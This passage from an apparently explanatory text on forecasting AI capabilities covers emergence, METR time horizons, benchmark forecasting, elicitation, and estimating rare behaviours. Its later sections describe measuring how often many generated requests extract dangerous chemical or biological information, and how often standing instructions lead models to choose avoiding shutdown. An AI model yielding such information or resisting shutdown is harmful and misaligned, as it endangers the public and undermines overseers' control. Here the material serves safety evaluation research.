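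Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of a very small model at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one copy at each size could have seen a sudden jump when a copy happened to land in the successful group. The split remained when the researchers scored the models by their largest error on any token, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

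They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, after resetting its last layer 80 times and training each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others reached at least 25%. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies did about as well as guessing or better. The copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so their scores are weaker evidence about knowledge than they first seem, although a user would still have found those copies useless for the exam.

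Randomness affects when an ability appears as well as whether it does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia, a set of public models with saved checkpoints and ten training runs for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded, but at different points in training, and the larger models learned earlier on average.

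Baherwani and colleagues also found that the bottleneck before the jump was learning which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. A language model selects these tokens with units called attention heads. To continue a repeated sequence, one head has to attend to the previous token and another has to find the place where the same thing happened before. They took a checkpoint from just after the jump, copied the attention patterns of its 16 most influential heads, and imposed them on the checkpoint from just before. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it already had the rest of what it needed. The same was true of two other simple tasks, completing a pattern and working out which person in a sentence receives something.

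A forecast for a given model size should therefore be a probability. If 30% of runs at some size would learn an ability, a single run will probably fail, and that failure is little help in predicting the next run. Repeating the largest training runs 80 times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much of the outcome is luck for those models.

### Warning signs inside a model

If a jump depends on several components forming, the first of them might serve as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers already knew that, for this ability, an attention head that looks at the previous token forms first. Using a single graphics card, Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps.

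Howe raised an alarm whenever the early head's score passed a fixed level. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired the ability earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). An alarm based on the training loss predicted the order of the runs equally well, but came only 50 steps before the ability. Howe used half of the runs for calibration and predicted a 300-step interval for each of the other 15, and the ability appeared within that interval every time.

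Howe then applied the rule, without changing it, to new models. It was right for all 10 models with a different width and less repetition in their training data, and for 9 out of 10 that learned a different artificial language. To test for false alarms, Howe built models that could never acquire the ability, for instance by removing all repetition from their training text. At first there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule gave false alarms for all 10 models that could not acquire the ability. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a small change in behaviour at the same time as the internal signal.

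The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear. A rule based on this ratio was right for all five models in a new blind test, but Howe has no explanation for it.

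Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for large models. If it did, and a large model acquired a dangerous ability at the end of a three-month training run, the warning would come about two weeks before the ability appeared. That could be enough time to pause the run or arrange tests, but it wouldn't be enough to build a defence.

All of these studies used models that are small by 2026 standards, and they tested abilities that somebody had already named. Snell and colleagues needed a benchmark and examples for fine-tuning. Howe needed to know which component forms first, and nobody knows that for most of the abilities people worry about, such as planning a biological attack. None of these methods could have led a forecaster in 2021 to test whether language models can predict reoffending.

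### What to do with a score near zero

Suppose a historian tests the best available model on dating 50 damaged medieval charters, and it gets none right. This result rules out surprisingly little, because a model with a true success rate of almost 6% would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible rates. For a harmful task, even a low rate can matter, because someone who succeeds 5% of the time and can try 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. This only helps an attacker who can recognise a success and loses little from each failure.

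Next, the historian can score the stages separately. To take invented figures, if the model transcribes 90% of the charters correctly, translates 90% of those, identifies the people named in 80% of what remains, and then works out the right date only 5% of the time, it would succeed on about 3% of charters overall. It would fail all 50 attempts about one time in five. If its success at dating rose to 50%, its overall success would rise to about 32%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on dating, which the historian can test on charters that experts have already transcribed. A measure that gives partial credit, such as how many years the answer is off, may show whether dating is improving, as long as the historian compares the result with guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends separating easy cases from hard ones, because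 averaging them can create an apparent threshold.

If the weights are available and a few hundred dated charters can be spared for training, the most informative experiment is to fine-tune models of several sizes. If the larger models begin to succeed after fine-tuning while the smaller ones still fail, the ability may emerge with a few times today's computing power. If none of them improves, it is probably further away, though the examples may have been poor. Testing models from several developers also helps, since a single model may have had an unlucky training run.

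The historian should then state a probability that models will reach a particular level of performance by a particular date. The historian should not attribute the zero to something that models supposedly can't do, which is how GPT-3's developers explained its result on Word in Context. The forecast also needs frequent checking, because on two of the four benchmarks that Snell and colleagues studied, their method could predict only about one doubling of computing power ahead. Waiting for a tenfold increase would therefore be too long. It is more sensible to repeat the test each time computing power doubles, and also whenever a developer changes its post-training or gives the model new tools.

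## Projecting measured trends forward

Once models succeed at a task some of the time, a forecaster can draw a line through past results and extend it to the date in question. The forecaster first has to choose what to plot and how far back to start, and different sensible choices can produce forecasts for the same month that differ more than fivefold.

The most influential trend of this kind is the length of task that AI agents can complete. It comes from the evaluation organisation METR.

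### How METR computes a time horizon

People can't tell from a benchmark score of 60% what a model could do for them, so METR converts scores into human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

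Agents then attempt each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For every agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and METR picks the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

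Suppose h is 5 hours and β is 0.6. The agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of half an hour, 50% on tasks of five hours and 20% on tasks of fifty hours. One person could correctly describe its horizon as five hours, using the 50% success rate, and another as half an hour, using the 80% rate.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours; agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

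METR also doesn't count many small tasks as one long task. By its definition, summarising a million pages of an archive is a task of a minute or two, done a million times, and a model with a short time horizon can do it. Time horizons are more useful for forecasting uses in which each step depends on the ones before it, such as debugging a complex program or running a research project.

### Choosing the window

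In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the calculation with more tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but the estimate for recent years became shorter. The table shows both sets of results and the horizons that the newer ones imply for December 2026, starting from five hours in November 2025.

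| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 20 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 41 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 110 hours |

The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. When METR switched to its new tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set better, but says it chose the tasks without a rigid rule and they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

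In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

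A forecaster can extend such a trend by multiplying today's horizon by 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon thirteen months later would be 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, which is a little over two days of a programmer's work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be about 61 hours, or about a week and a half of work.

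Going from five hours to a working week of about 40 hours takes three doublings. These took at most a year, an average of four months or less each, so the trend line that assumed a doubling every seven months was clearly too slow. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to about 12. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those limits become about 35 and 148 hours after thirteen months. This range is wider than the gap between the two forecasts above, so a forecaster who reports only "61 hours" leaves out most of the uncertainty.

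### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. In most jobs, by contrast, people draw on what they already know about a project, and it may take months to find out whether their work was any good. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee could do in two hours, since someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

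Horizons also differ between fields. METR (2026) reports that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models' vision was poor. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, how long a task took humans barely predicted whether a model would succeed, so a horizon for that kind of task would mean little.

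For its November update, METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that during reinforcement learning a program can check thousands of answers to a coding problem in minutes, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

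The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is large enough to discredit the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the horizon inferred from benchmarks was almost 27 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes based on OpenAI's own figures and 9 minutes based on Google's.

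These ratios are less certain than they look. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours instead of using METR's measurements of these models. Some requests from real researchers may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would shorten the internal horizons. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggests that benchmarks overstate models' ability to do real work. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

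A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real research also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmarks by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

The success rate to use for the horizon also depends on the application. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, for instance when errors are serious and hard to spot. It can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of flaws. For an attacker who can tolerate many failures, the 20% horizon would be more relevant, which was fifty hours in the example above.

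### Why long horizons are hard to measure

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. As agents began to pass most of the long tasks, the few they still failed determined where the curve crossed 50%.

METR's (2026) analysis of the method shows that a few tasks can substantially change the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public reduced this to just over 7 hours. The model's high scores on a few public machine-learning problems explained almost all of the difference. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those problems.

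The second, stranger result is that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when the analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% success at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

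The human times are uncertain too. People with similar qualifications can take very different amounts of time over the same task, and METR ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

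If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line sits too high but has the same slope. Even a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only 3.3 doublings, or about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short.

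Statisticians have also asked whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

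Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's figures closely match a general score of ability that doesn't use human time as its unit, so METR's chart may be a good record of progress even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Their objection matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would let horizons jump with little real improvement, and a steep rise would make them stall while models kept improving.

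### Forecasting a benchmark in two steps

Many forecasts concern a particular skill, such as breaking into computers, for which nobody has a long series of measured horizons. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The simplest fitted a curve directly to scores plotted against date or computing power. The others first predicted a model's general ability and then used that to predict the score.

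They measured general ability in two ways. One was the first principal component, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model's Elo rating rises more when it beats a strong model than when it beats a weak one.

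In the version they used for their forecasts, the first step is a straight line and the second an S-shaped curve:

Elo = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(e₁ × Elo + f)))

They fitted c and d to the best models at each date, because the best models determine what people can do first. They fitted e₁ and f to all the models, assuming that the same ability leads to the same score whether or not a model is among the best. The curve levels off near 100%, so the forecast can't exceed 100%, whereas a straight line eventually would.

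To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This procedure, called backtesting, shows how well a method would have predicted later results from earlier data. For the best models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from the date, 9.5 when they used Elo as an intermediate step, and 8.2 when they used the principal component instead. They chose Elo for the real forecasts because almost every leading model had a rating.

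The forecasts were for agents, whereas the backtest had used tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. An agent's performance depends heavily on the software around the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, but 62% with the best publicly known setup. They therefore made two forecasts for each benchmark for January 2026, one assuming little effort spent on the setup and one assuming a lot. The forecasts were 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

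Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest results at the end of 2025. The higher forecast was therefore about six points too high, a smaller error than expected from the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Their curve also assumed that a model could eventually solve every problem, which isn't true if some problems are faulty.

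A forecast one year ahead with an error of six points is useful for planning, but it doesn't show when programmers will hand over their work to models. The method also needs a benchmark on which models already score above zero but well below the maximum.

### A forecast that looked too low within two months

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress seemed faster, so Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

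In February, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, less than three months after Opus 4.5 had reached five. The estimate alone proved little, because its confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included the roughly 6.4 hours that the old seven-month trend would have predicted. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and other agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

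If the reported figure of 40 hours, a working week, is about right for GPT-6 Astra, Cotra's January median was too low. But 40 hours is at the edge of the January range and well below the revised March forecast. The comparison is uncertain because the models are newer and the tasks differ, but widening the January forecast would have worked about as well as adopting the March one.

Forecasters had also recently made the opposite mistake. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that a jump to eight-hour horizons had not happened, though there had seemed to be good arguments for it. Progress in 2025 was faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, but without large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

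A related series shows how quickly a long-range forecast can go out of date. Researchers measured models' no-CoT time horizon, the length of problem they can solve without writing out intermediate steps. With data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new model's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

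Cotra also doubts that horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks. Nobody can split an hour of debugging between six people, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and almost every project that takes years of work consists of smaller ones. If agents can reliably do two weeks of work and can also divide and coordinate projects, they might complete projects of almost any length without a longer horizon. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, which might then be automated sooner than the horizon alone would suggest.

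### When the line bends

Even a long and regular trend can be a poor guide to what comes next. By early 2026, OpenAI's pre-training loss had declined slowly and steadily for four years, so a forecaster would have had good reason to expect the same pace to continue. By METR's calculation, the loss has since fallen about seven times as fast.

The difference matters a great deal for forecasts of sudden capabilities, because many of them depend on when the loss will reach a threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once OpenAI's loss is 0.15 lower than at the start of 2026. The loss would take almost seven years to fall that far at the old rate of about 0.022 a year, but less than one year at the new rate. A forecaster who knew the threshold but assumed the old rate would overestimate the time a government had to prepare by about six years.

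When the rate of change in one trend shifts, a forecaster should check other trends, but the shift alone isn't enough to predict how far they will move. Growth in time horizons had already sped up during 2024 and 2025, mainly because developers were improving models in other ways while pre-training loss was still falling slowly. Faster pre-training progress could add to those gains, or replace some of them if developers shift computing power away from reinforcement learning.

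### Which line to trust, and for how long

The data series should match the use as closely as possible. A forecaster can start from METR's time horizons to predict whether agents will take over programming projects. For customer service or laboratory work, a short record of real results is probably better than a long record of software tasks. If the only long series measures something quite different from the use, the forecaster can take the slope from that series and estimate the gap separately, as with the factor of 33 that Naam found for OpenAI.

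The window of data used to fit a trend should start when the current causes of progress became important. Models from 2019 provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects agents, which is a reason to start in 2023 or 2024. But a short window contains few models, so one unusual release can change the slope of the line. It's reasonable to calculate the forecast with at least two windows and treat the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

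Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR gives an example from a model of AI timelines by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one assumption, about how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Expert panels that forecast time horizons face the same problem.

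We can apply these choices to the condition in the earlier question about online shops, that by the end of 2027 an agent on public sale can complete week-long office tasks 80% of the time. Assume that the best 50% horizon in November 2026 is 40 hours and that the 80% horizon is a tenth of that, or 4 hours. To reach a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon must then grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. That would happen in November 2027, just before the deadline, if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in October 2028 if each takes seven. These dates are for software tasks, and if office work is 33 times harder for agents, even the faster rate reaches the target only in the middle of 2029. On these assumptions, the chance of meeting the condition is well under 50%, although a further acceleration or a better setup could change that.

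Short extrapolations are easier to defend for decisions about safety. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the trend by only six months, using an aggressive rate, and concluded that further development in that time would pose a low risk for the threats it had considered. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. AI systems that speed up AI research could also cause a break. METR examined that possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

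A forecaster should distrust a projected trend when models score near the test's maximum, when the forecast extends beyond the longest tasks anyone has timed, or when developers change how they improve models. It helps to write down in advance which results would count as a break in the trend. If the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, for example, the forecaster might decide to redo the forecast if two successive leading models fall outside the predicted range, or if agents complete a real project several times longer than their measured horizon. Under the second rule, Cotra would have had to revise the January forecast as soon as agents wrote the browser and the compiler, whatever METR's chart showed.

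## Finding capabilities that existing models already have

A trend line shows what models could do in the setups their testers gave them. Someone who finds a better setup can do much more with the same model. For example, better software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. New uses can therefore appear between releases, and a forecaster who watches only for new models will miss them.

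Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability on a task that somebody already has in mind. Researchers have also begun to automate the search for abilities that nobody has thought to test, and to estimate how often a model will produce behaviors too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

### From a better prompt to a team of agents

The easiest method is to change the prompt. The best-known example is asking the model to think step by step, which researchers described in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so for about two years its users could have got better answers to mathematics problems if they had known to ask this. Newer models reason this way without being told, so the prompt now helps less.

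A prompt can also supply knowledge that experts rarely write down. Anthropic describes a project on diagnosing rare diseases in which Claude's approach differed substantially from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic process step by step and gave it to Claude, which then performed well.

Tools take more work to set up than prompts, but they can fix weaknesses that prompts can't. When a research team asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, even the strongest made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team added a conventional retrieval program, according to Anthropic. Biomni, an agent, gives a model access to hundreds of biological tools. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that in ten tests, experts rated Biomni's instructions for cloning DNA at about 4.5 out of 5, level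 with those of human experts and much higher than those of Claude 4 Sonnet alone. A safety test of the model without tools would have underestimated what a biologist could do with the two together.

More computing time per answer helps most when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, the model can write a hundred solutions, and a second model, called a verifier, can pick the best. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and access to the model's weights or to a training service. It can also help to predict sudden jumps in capability.

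Teams of agents usually cost the most to run. In Claude Science, a research workbench from Anthropic, one agent divides a project among others and another checks citations and calculations. The workbench connects them to more than 60 scientific databases, but it runs on existing Claude models (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic used it with two general-purpose models to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch has usually taken specialists months. Two outside firms made and tested the designs, and some bound several times more tightly than the best published result, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

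### How much training a better setup is worth

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with a new technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

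The estimates are based on published results rather than new experiments, and many are only lower limits. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools improved Toolformer's results by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives some of the other estimates.

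| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a few solved examples | more than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for intermediate steps | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Adding tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | more than 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
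| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Agents that share out and check work | more than 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |

If a developer's training compute quadruples every year, a gain of 5 equals a little over a year of growth and a gain of 20 a little over two years. But these gains apply only to the tasks researchers measured. More training improves a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator mostly helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure, and they don't know how far the gains add up when someone combines several techniques. The estimates also come from models that are now old.

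*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes improvements made after pre-training in its estimate of the overall pace of progress. It estimates that larger training runs and better training methods produce more than tenfold growth a year, and that including the later improvements raises this to more than thirtyfold. On these figures, someone who looked only at pre-training would miss a factor of about three every year.

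For catastrophic risk, the low cost of these techniques matters as much as the gains. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can afford to improve one whose weights are public, and its developer can't foresee everything they will try. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. For example, a developer that expected outsiders to find improvements worth a fivefold increase in training compute could start these measures at the capability level of a model trained with a fifth of the compute of a dangerous one.

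### Having one model invent tasks for another

None of this helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a language model come up with the tests. They call this model the scientist and the model being tested the subject, and one model can play both roles.

The procedure keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The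 archive records tasks the subject consistently solves as discovered capabilities and tasks it consistently fails as failure modes.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgement (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though they were slightly too high.

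Agreement was worse on tasks that people rated very difficult, which is where an unexpected ability would matter most. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues display is also doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views, and it described a pyramid. But on the most natural reading, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no such object exists. Anyone using the method to look for dangerous abilities should therefore check surprising results by hand.

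The search was also far from complete, since about 20% of new proposals still counted as interestingly new after 5,000 rounds. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, the search found 2,873 kinds of task, including some much stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues conclude that several scientists would find a wider range of tasks than one. But models that learned from similar text may share blind spots, and all the tasks were single exchanges in text, so the experiments provide little evidence about what agents could do over a long project.

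### Behaviours too rare for an ordinary test

A model's answers vary, so a tester may miss something the model does only occasionally. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per query of giving usable instructions for a weapon. The chance that a tester sees this at least once in 1,000 queries is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. If the public then sends 10 million such queries, the model will give usable instructions about 100 times. The tester would have needed about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

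Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. Instead of noting only whether each query succeeded, they calculated the probability that it would. For a specific harmful sentence, they could work this out from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, without running the query millions of times. Some queries are much more effective than others, and the best one in a large batch is usually better than the best one in a small batch. They found that this improvement roughly follows a formula:

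−ln p(n) = K × n^(−c)

Here p(n) is the success probability of roughly the best query out of n, and K and c are constants fitted to the ten most effective queries in the test. The following example uses invented figures in which −ln p halves each time n grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Chance that the best query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
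| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no successes. But from the first two rows, the tester could predict that a set of 100,000 queries would include one that works about one time in seven.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to predict how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give developers false reassurance.

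In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they counted any answer containing a key term for the substance as a success, not just one specific sentence. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers such as avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. However, a model's choices on a multiple-choice test may differ from what it does as an agent.

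The main weakness is the assumption that later queries resemble the ones in the test, because real attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Fitting the formula to only ten queries also makes the result sensitive to luck. The researchers never checked a forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as its test used, whereas companies handle billions of queries a day. A developer could instead search directly for a prompt that produces the behaviour, but Jones and colleagues point out that this may turn up prompts no user would ever write, or miss the behaviour by searching among the wrong prompts.

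### Two surprises from 2026

Researchers sometimes find a new capability by giving a model a new problem. By the time Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that its researchers had used the same model to discover better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

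Another case in cryptography concerned the history of a set of elliptic curves that much of the web relies on, which the US government published as a standard in 2000. The curves were derived from numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, so some people suspected a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. People had followed this lead, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

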